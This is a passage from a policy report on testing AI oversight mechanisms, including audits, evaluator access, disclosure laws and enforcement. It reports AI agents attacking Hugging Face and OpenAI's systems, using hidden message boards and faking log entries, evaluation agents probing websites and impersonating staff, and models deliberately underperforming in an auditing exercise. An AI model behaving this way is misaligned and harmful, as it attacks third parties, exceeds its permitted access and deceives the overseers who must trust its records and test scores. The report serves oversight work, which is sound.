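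All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners published a harder exercise in December 2025. The red team produced five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests while the rest did not. The investigators could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. One method, which gave each model some extra training, revealed the hidden ability. But it also improved some of the models that had not underperformed, so an evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly flagged them.

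AI systems can do some of this work. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the cause of the flaw in Marks's model in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it pooled the findings of many separate investigations. Newer models are probably much better. An oversight body that wants to rely on an AI auditor should test it before each year's audits, using a new exercise that includes some models that have no flaw.

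### What OpenAI let METR examine

Even a skilled evaluator can report only what the developer lets it see. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions.

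| Topic | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, 2026 | Unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
| Agents' behavior | Which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, how they cooperated, and whether they hid anything | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances |
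| Causes | Whether the hacking benchmark contributed, a question OpenAI asked to add | How training had produced the behavior, and how to correct it |
| OpenAI's conduct | Nothing | Its safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the full extent of the security breach |

An oversight body would want most of the information in the last column. METR's findings are evidence of what the agents did in early July, but not that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that its repairs would work.

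OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published version of METR's report. METR kept the right to say whether it thought anything important was missing. Its private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

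METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar but more direct pressure, because they depended on the firms they audited for their next job.

METR checked how complete OpenAI's transcripts were, using a method that would be useful in any audit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack, and produced a much larger set after METR pointed out gaps. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Auditors can check other records the same way, by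 taking entries from one list and looking for them in another. OpenAI supplied both lists here, and the check would be stronger if one came from another source.

The volume of material was also a problem. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". An automated search for faked log entries missed some that the investigators already knew about.

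A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and called for "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can demand evidence and decides what to publish. But access alone would achieve little if a developer could ignore the findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* makes this point about outside testing before release.

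An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", saying its investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

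Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. A written agreement before each audit could name the people the auditor may interview, list the few subjects they must not discuss, and protect them from punishment for discussing anything else. Testers could then privately ask a random sample of employees whether they know about the agreement and trust it.

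### When the evaluator causes the incident

Evaluators run dangerous agents themselves, so an oversight body also has to check whether evaluators can contain those agents. In October 2026, agents run by the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. This happened three times during an outside evaluation of whether AI behaves as intended. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents reached no private data.

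Other evaluators have had similar trouble. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the security company Irregular reports that it invented a name for the target in a hacking test, and the name turned out to belong to a real website. Most agents stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real site, which they could reach because the test environment had internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident, in which its agents acted against real people through the software platform GitHub. AISI told GitHub before publishing its account, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and said it planned to have METR review the incident. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their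 design before resuming most of its work around October 1.

These repairs are sensible, but the institute's description of them doesn't show that they work. To check, an outside tester could set up a harmless decoy website just beyond the limits of an evaluation and direct a scripted program to contact it. Only one or two managers would know about the test. The tester would record how long the staff took to notice the traffic, stop the run and tell the decoy's owner. The state reporting laws place duties on developers, so evaluators' contracts should require them to report such incidents as well.

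### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can mislead people with accurate test results by publishing only the good ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote on anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models in the weeks before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said they welcomed more submissions from any developer.

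Testing many versions is a normal way to improve a product, but publishing the highest score as if it were the only one is misleading. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about five points in either direction, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average.

Developers can also choose which benchmark results to report. If a model and its rival are equally good, the model will come out ahead on about 10 of 20 benchmarks by luck, and its developer can publish only those 10. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has begun an initiative to audit benchmarks. Auditing benchmarks won't reveal which results a developer left out, though.

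An auditor can look for missing results by comparing the developer's published results with its records of every test run, including the bills for computing time. To check whether the auditor does this, testers can add a few unpublished bad scores to the records. It would also help to require the developer, before testing starts, to file a list of the benchmarks it will use and the version it will submit, and then to publish every result.

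### Testing Illinois's auditors before 2028

Illinois's annual audits will have stronger safeguards than Gujarat's old system. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also provides for conflict-of-interest screening and publication of audit reports.

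But the developer still hires the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Although payment can't depend on the result, the law doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the next year.

Illinois could spend 2027 testing how much this matters. Suppose three developers and five audit firms agree to a trial. The Illinois Auditor General, who normally audits state agencies, would run it and keep the answers sealed.

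Under random assignment, the Auditor General excludes any firm with a conflict of interest, then draws lots to decide who audits each developer. The developers pay into a common fund, which pays every auditor the same flat fee. After the trial, developers could keep using the draw under current law by agreeing to hire whichever firm it selects. Making the draw compulsory would probably require amending the law.

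**Planted defects.** Engineers and lawyers build a complete set of records for an imaginary developer and hide 12 violations in them. One might be a security check that the developer promised in its framework but never carried out. Another might be a published risk assessment that describes tests on an earlier version of the model. The most serious is the developer's failure to report an incident to the state as required. The records also contain 12 oddities that break no rule. All five firms audit the same records separately. The real records of the developers that volunteered also contain a few planted defects, which the audit firms don't know about and the Auditor General removes before anybody publishes a report.

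**Re-performance.** A different firm repeats a random fifth of each real audit from the original records, without seeing the first firm's conclusions. American regulators already do a milder check on financial auditors by inspecting their working papers. In 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board concluded that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. A firm that starts again from the original records might find a log that the auditor never opened, which an inspector reading only the working papers could miss.

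To pass, a firm must find at least 10 of the 12 violations in the imaginary developer's records, including the unreported incident, and wrongly flag at most two of the oddities as violations. Ignoring the limit on false alarms, a firm that finds 90% of violations would pass about 82% of the time, and one that finds 60% would pass about 7% of the time. The test is good enough to screen out weak firms, but showing that a firm misses very little would take dozens more cases, as with covert tests.

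The trial would also show whether the legal standard is clear. The auditor must decide whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A firm could find all 12 violations and still conclude that the developer had substantially complied. If the five firms find mostly the same violations but reach different conclusions, the state needs to define the phrase before it replaces any auditors.

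From the second year, Illinois could pay a bonus for accuracy, as Gujarat did. The bonus would depend on how well a firm's findings matched the planted answers and the repeated work, whether or not the findings favored the developer. Because the law bans payment that depends on an audit's results, the legislature should state that this bonus is allowed.

### Cost and confidentiality

Honest auditing costs more, and developers will object to the expense. Gujarat's trial paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, largely because the usual price didn't cover the measurements. METR's six days at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing on top of the investigators' time. But the Illinois requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If an audit cost $2 million and the trial added another $1 million, the total would be less than 0.6% of any covered company's annual revenue,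 and much less than that for the leading developers.

A harder problem is that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and repeating an audit takes some of them away from other work. Repeating only a fifth of each audit reduces the time they lose. Random assignment could also send a firm that specializes in security to judge a biological risk assessment. The Auditor General can make this less likely by drawing lots only among firms with the relevant skills, though with five firms this may leave only two to choose from.

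The other objection is that more outsiders would see trade secrets. The law already gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The imaginary developer's records add no risk because they are fictional, but re-performance adds some because a second firm sees part of the same material. That firm's staff could work on the developer's premises, as METR's did, and agree not to work for a competitor for a year afterwards.

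Software can protect some secrets during a model evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents the developer from training a model on them. The partners published the method but not the model's score. An earlier demonstration in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used the small, outdated model GPT-2 and five rows of sample data.

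Such software is less useful to an auditor, who has to read messages and logs to learn whether staff followed the company's framework. Illinois could let developers keep the most sensitive records in a locked room, where the auditor and the second firm would read them. If a developer refused to show a record even on those terms, the auditor should state in the published report what kind of record was withheld and what conclusion the auditor could not reach without it.

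## Testing disclosure rules and their enforcement

Auditors see records that a company keeps private, but anyone can read what it publishes. Legislators who write disclosure rules hope that customers, journalists or officials will notice when a company does something wrong. That can happen only if the company publishes the document, the document is true and somebody reads it. Testers can check all of this in five steps:

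1. Draw a random sample of the companies that the rule might cover, and look for their disclosures.
2. Repeat the oversight body's own checks on the same documents and compare the results.
3. Pick one decision and demand the company's full record of it.
4. Start from events that other people recorded, and see whether the company disclosed them.
5. Find out who uses the disclosures, and what they do differently as a result.

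New York City's law on automated hiring tools is the best case to learn from, because outsiders have tested it twice.

### What New York employers must publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

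The auditor reports impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this test, so two employers could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit.

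### Why silence proved nothing

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these disclosures in a study reported in *Null Compliance* (2024). The researchers, who trained the students, started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They added leading internship providers and employers that had already posted audits, then removed those too far from New York. They drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as an applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about any disclosures the search had missed.

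Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, and other employers may behave differently.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might:

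- not use such a tool;
- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- have sent its notices by email or post;
- have posted the documents where nobody could find them.

Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, but outsiders can't tell which applies. The researchers call this null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

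The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might do this because a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fines. If 40 of 100 audited tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers published 90% of the good audits and 5% of the bad ones, readers would see 54 good audits and two bad ones. They might conclude that about 4% of tools have a ratio below 0.8, instead of 40%.

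*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and that all audits go in one public repository. The city could also require every large employer to state each year whether it uses such a tool. An employer that failed to answer would then be in violation, and a single record of the tool's use could show that a "no" was false.

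California's SB 53 has less of this problem, because only a few companies are large enough to need a safety framework and outsiders know who they are. But a developer must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the developer is the first to judge whether an update is substantial. Silence about accidents is also hard to interpret, because the law doesn't require developers to report most near misses. When KQED covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and their competitors may have had none or may not have looked for any.

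### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

The second test was the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The audit, published in December 2025, covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025.

The auditors first tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of test calls at 12. With so few calls, the true share of misrouted complaints could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, but even 43% would be a serious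 failure.

According to the same post, the department received two complaints in two years. If 75% of real complaints were also misrouted, people filed only about eight, so misrouting explains only part of the low number. Job seekers seldom know that software rejected them, and they can't tell whether the law covers it.

The auditors then repeated some of the department's reviews. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though some companies may have had more than one. The potential violations involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the public posting.

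The department missed 16 of the 17 cases (94%) if all of them are real and include the one it found, or seven of eight (88%) if only eight are real. Nobody has published a ruling on each case, so the auditors may have been too strict in some. But differences of judgment can't be the department's whole explanation, because its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help when deciding whether companies had complied. A better design would send every disagreement to a third reviewer who doesn't know which side raised it.

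The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Because all of them had published something, the comparison measures how well the department reviewed published audits. It can't show how many other employers broke the law by publishing nothing.

### The city's reply

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because a department that rarely receives complaints and overlooks problems in the documents it reads would see little evidence of violations even if they were common.

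Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office and stronger reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the auditors had found. These refusals matter because the accepted changes mostly improve how the department handles complaints, and *Null Compliance* explains why few people can make them.

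Eight months later, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. A dozen more test calls would be an easy way to check whether it had carried out one of them. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study may produce useful evidence, but it doesn't make employers that disclose nothing any easier to investigate.

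The city has a similar problem with its own software. A separate state audit, covered by City & State (2026), found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. Connecticut may repeat the problem. From October 2027, employers there must give notice when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision about a worker, and the employer will usually know best how much the output counted.

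### Demanding the record of one decision

When an employer discloses nothing, its internal records could show why. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a way to test whether such records exist. In a proof drill, an examiner picks one recent decision that AI influenced, and the company must quickly produce a file that lets an outsider reconstruct the decision. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, but the limit would depend on the risk.

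The file has four parts. For a rejected job applicant, they would be:

- the application, the tool's score, the recruiter's decision and any later changes, all with times;
- the version of the tool in use that day, its instructions and settings, and the approval for any important change to them;
- the information that shaped the score, and where it came from;
- the person responsible, the checks they made, and what the employer changed afterwards.

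A company that has a long ethics policy but can't produce this file has a gap in its controls. Bouzoukas does not treat this as proof of wrongdoing. The company should name someone to fix the gap, and the examiner should then repeat the drill with another case. The proposal has no trial results yet, so nobody knows how many companies would pass.

The examiner has to choose the case, preferably at random, because a company could prepare one perfect file in advance. One case is also a weak test, since a company that can reconstruct only 80% of its decisions will usually pass a single drill but will produce ten complete files out of ten only 11% of the time. Examiners should also compare each file with something the company doesn't control, such as the rejection email the applicant received, because 72 hours is long enough to invent a missing record.

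Proof drills could also resolve some cases of null compliance. Suppose an employer says that its recruiters only glance at the tool's score. The examiner requests 200 files in which the tool recommended rejection and finds that recruiters rejected 196 of the applicants. The recruiters may have reached the same conclusions independently, so the examiner asks other recruiters to judge those 196 applicants without seeing the scores. If the second group would have advanced 60 of the applicants, the score probably mattered much more than the employer said.

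Sources disagree on whether the city can demand such files without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power under the law to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department should settle this before it plans compulsory drills. Meanwhile, it could try a drill with employers that volunteer, or with a city agency that uses a hiring tool.

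### Comparing filings with known incidents

Researchers can also start with known accidents and check whether companies disclosed them. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events in their filings. Many earlier studies looked at how companies describe AI risks in these filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), for example, provides a public tool that extracts passages by keyword. Such research can show that a company warned about AI in general, but not that it left out a particular accident.

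In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took the 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure.

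| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

On a second look, they thought one of the three legal disclosures was specific enough to belong in the first row, which would raise that row's count to five. The general warnings were often only loosely relevant. Just 84 of the 278 mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved in the incident.

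To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full all the filings relevant to 40 incidents for which they had found no specific disclosure. They found nothing that the search had missed. But a sample of 40 can't rule out missed disclosures for up to about 7% of the 300 incidents in the table's last two rows, or roughly 21. Even if the search missed that many, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for more than three-quarters of the incidents, but leaving out the largest contributors hardly changed the result.

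A company that omits an incident from its filings hasn't necessarily broken the law. Securities law generally requires companies to disclose material information, which is information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it could cost. A chatbot's harmful answer may matter a great deal to the person who received it without affecting the value of a huge company. During the period, American securities rules also had no specific requirement to report AI incidents, whereas one of the forms has a dedicated item for cyberattacks. The study also didn't cover company websites or investor calls, where a company might have discussed an incident.

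The few specific disclosures fit this explanation, because they mostly involved large losses or formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise robotaxi business. Only two of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla rated severe led to a disclosure of the incident or its legal consequences. However, there were only seven such disclosures in total, which is too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

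The result is therefore evidence that securities filings are a poor source of information about AI accidents, and an oversight body shouldn't count on them as a backup for incident reports. It doesn't measure how often companies fail to disclose incidents that securities law requires them to disclose. For that, lawyers would first have to decide which of the 307 incidents were material, without seeing whether the company had disclosed them. The comparison also omits accidents that never reached the press, as well as 243 incidents that were excluded because they involved private companies.

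### Could a safety framework be proved false?

Checking a disclosure against outside facts works only if some fact could contradict it. SB 53 gives large AI developers a reason to be vague, because it requires them to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves.

A dispute in February 2026 showed that compliance can depend on how a few words are interpreted. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it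 had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders would have trouble disproving its conclusion. OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The framework doesn't name a test and a passing score that could settle the disagreement. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

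Testers could at least find out whether the wording was ambiguous by giving the framework, as it stood before the release, to six lawyers and engineers who hadn't followed the dispute. Each would decide alone whether a model with a high cybersecurity rating but little autonomy needed the safeguards. If they were guessing yes or no at random, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents during the dispute, thought the wording was clear, but his reading is a poor substitute for this test because he is only one person and already knew both sides' arguments.

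The same readers could review a whole framework before any dispute arises. For each promise, they would write down a fact that would prove it false and who could discover that fact. The promises below are invented.

| Promise | Fact that would prove it false | Who could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| We use safeguards appropriate to the risk | None, if the developer decides what is appropriate | Nobody |
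| Highly autonomous models get extra safeguards | A model that scored above the limit and lacked them, if the framework names a test and a limit | The developer's staff or an auditor |
| Staff monitor every test of a dangerous model | A test that nobody monitored | The developer's staff or an auditor |
| An outside evaluator has 20 working days with each model before release | A release after only 12 days | The evaluator |

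If most of a framework's promises resemble the first, the developer can hardly violate the framework, and years without a violation are weak evidence of safety. The last promise is easy to check, but a developer could keep it while ignoring everything the evaluator found. A good framework therefore needs promises about results as well as procedures.

Testers also need dated copies of developers' frameworks. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer accused of breaking a promise might argue that it had already changed the promise internally. A red team playing the developer could try this defense on a panel of lawyers. If the panel accepted it, California could rule out the defense by making changes take effect only when they are published.

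California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, also compares assurances with events. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes it as accusing the company of deceptive safety claims. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, yet learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when the victim told it, days later. That delay is evidence that the monitoring failed, but it doesn't by itself prove that there was none, since staff can watch a system and still miss an attack.

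The complaint's opening page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A state can therefore challenge a misleading safety claim without relying on a developer's duty to follow its framework, but officials still need records. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's claims. A developer that had run proof drills would at least know whether it could produce a full account of an incident, and officials would know what a complete answer looked like.

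### Whether anyone uses the disclosure

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to help job seekers avoid biased hiring tools. Cornell students searching for the law's bias audits often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, even though they had training and knew what to look for. None of the audits they found explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removed 20% of the possible impact ratios, mostly for indigenous groups. As a result, the audits did not help the applicants who had the least information about their chances.

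An experiment could show whether clearer disclosure would help job applicants. Testers could give 200 job seekers audits of two invented employers, one of which uses a hiring tool that rejects far more women. Half would see the usual tables, and half would see a single page in plain language. Testers would then ask which employer treats women worse. If neither group did much better than chance, making more employers publish audits wouldn't help applicants choose.

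Officials are more likely than the public to read AI developers' frameworks and transparency reports. Testers could ask the attorney general's staff who read each document, how soon, and what they did next. Testers could also write a framework and a transparency report for an invented developer, with five contradictions between them, and give both to staff mixed with a consistent pair. They would then count how many of the five contradictions staff found and how many staff reported that weren't there.

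A disclosure rule may change what companies do even if few people read the disclosures. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of Local Law 144. A test that counted only readers would miss this effect. But avoiding a tool may not make hiring fairer, because the recruiters who do the work instead may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

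## Acting on the results and keeping the test sound

When a mechanism falls short of its pass mark, officials can repair it, rely on it for less, add a second safeguard, or delay. The right choice depends on what went wrong as well as how often. If an office misses a third of its reports because nobody reads one inbox, it can fix the fault in a week, but if it misses a tenth because developers lie to it, it may need a new law.

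Relying less on a mechanism means changing the decisions that depend on it. A state whose incident reporting has failed a test should keep collecting reports but stop treating a year with few reports as evidence that developers are safe.

Delay should be the rarest choice, because a weak mechanism does the most harm when it replaces a stronger one. Suppose that inspectors who read developers' logs catch 70% of serious incidents, and a new reporting channel catches 60%. If the state ends the inspections when the channel opens, the share caught falls from 70% to 60%. If it keeps both, and the incidents each one misses are independent, the share rises to 88%. The state should therefore open the channel on time and delay only the decision to end the inspections.

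### Matching the response to the failure

The table below suits an office like New York's, where passing the test means missing at most 10% of reportable incidents. The figures and deadlines are illustrative. An office should settle its own version before the test, because officials who have just failed will be tempted to choose the mildest response.

| Result of the test | Response | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
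|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office misses 10–25% of cases, from one cause that staff can fix | Repair the fault, and have a second official reread a sample of closed files in the meantime | Head of the office | 30 days | New cases that exploit the same fault, within 60 days |
| The office misses more than 25%, or the misses have many causes | Stop treating silence as evidence of safety, and add a second safeguard, such as searches of developers' logs | Superintendent of Financial Services | 90 days | The full range of cases, within six months |
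| The office loses a report of imminent danger | Put an official on call, then repair the ordinary route | Head of the office | 24 hours for the stopgap, 30 days for the repair | An unannounced call within two weeks, then one every quarter |
| The office escalates too many harmless reports | Repair the sorting rules | Head of the office | 60 days | Harmless and serious cases together, in case the repair has raised the miss rate |
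| The office handles every report well, but the law leaves out serious events | Ask developers to report those events voluntarily, and send the legislature an amendment | Governor's counsel | The next legislative session | The new wording applied to past incidents that its drafters did not use |
| The office can't detect a false report | Delay any plan to relax other checks, and seek access to records that developers can't alter | Attorney general | Six months to propose the new powers | A red team that tells a different lie |

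Each row has a single owner, because two owners can each wait for the other to act. The owner also needs the power to make the repair. The head of the office can reassign staff but can't amend a statute, so a gap in the law has to go to someone who can introduce a bill. Someone other than the owner should run the retest.

With few cases, the office can't be sure which row it belongs in. If it misses 3 of 20 planted reports, its measured miss rate is 15%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. When a missed report could cost lives, the office should base its response on the upper end of that range until it has tested more cases.

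### Lessons without owners

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, health services, local bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. According to Hallett (2024) in *Module 1 report*, the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week and involved 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that social care would have needed a great deal of extra support to take the patients whom hospitals planned to move there to free beds.

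Nobody mentioned the main conclusion when the responsible committee of ministers met in February 2017. The committee asked for a board to continue the work, then never met again. The board held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, so at least that many must have been incomplete when the virus reached Britain in January. Hallett rejects Brexit as the sole explanation, because the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline.

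Completing all 22 would still have left a large gap, because Cygnus started after the disease had spread and the players never practiced stopping it. Exercise Alice, held eight months earlier, came closer to what Britain would face in 2020 because it dealt with MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did. Officials did not produce the briefing paper or complete a plan for quarantine.

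American officials had much less time. In August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day functional exercise about a new strain of influenza, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. HHS also lacked the money it expected to need as soon as a dangerous new strain appeared, more than $10 billion. The country couldn't make enough masks, vaccines or syringes for itself.

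HHS finished the report in January 2020. Officials at HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency later said that the pandemic had arrived before they could act on the findings, according to GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021). Having only five months is a reasonable excuse for not acting on this exercise, but many of the faults were older. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats that federal agencies held jointly from 2009 to 2019. It read 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found problems with coordination and information sharing throughout the decade. The agencies did not routinely work together to look for such patterns. GAO couldn't obtain a detailed account of 32 of the 74 exercises, in some cases because nobody had written one.

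HHS could not have fixed the worst faults by itself. Only Congress could provide the $10 billion, and the power to direct other departments had to come from the president or Congress. A list of lessons addressed to HHS therefore included several that HHS couldn't carry out.

### Twenty-four passes before a bailout

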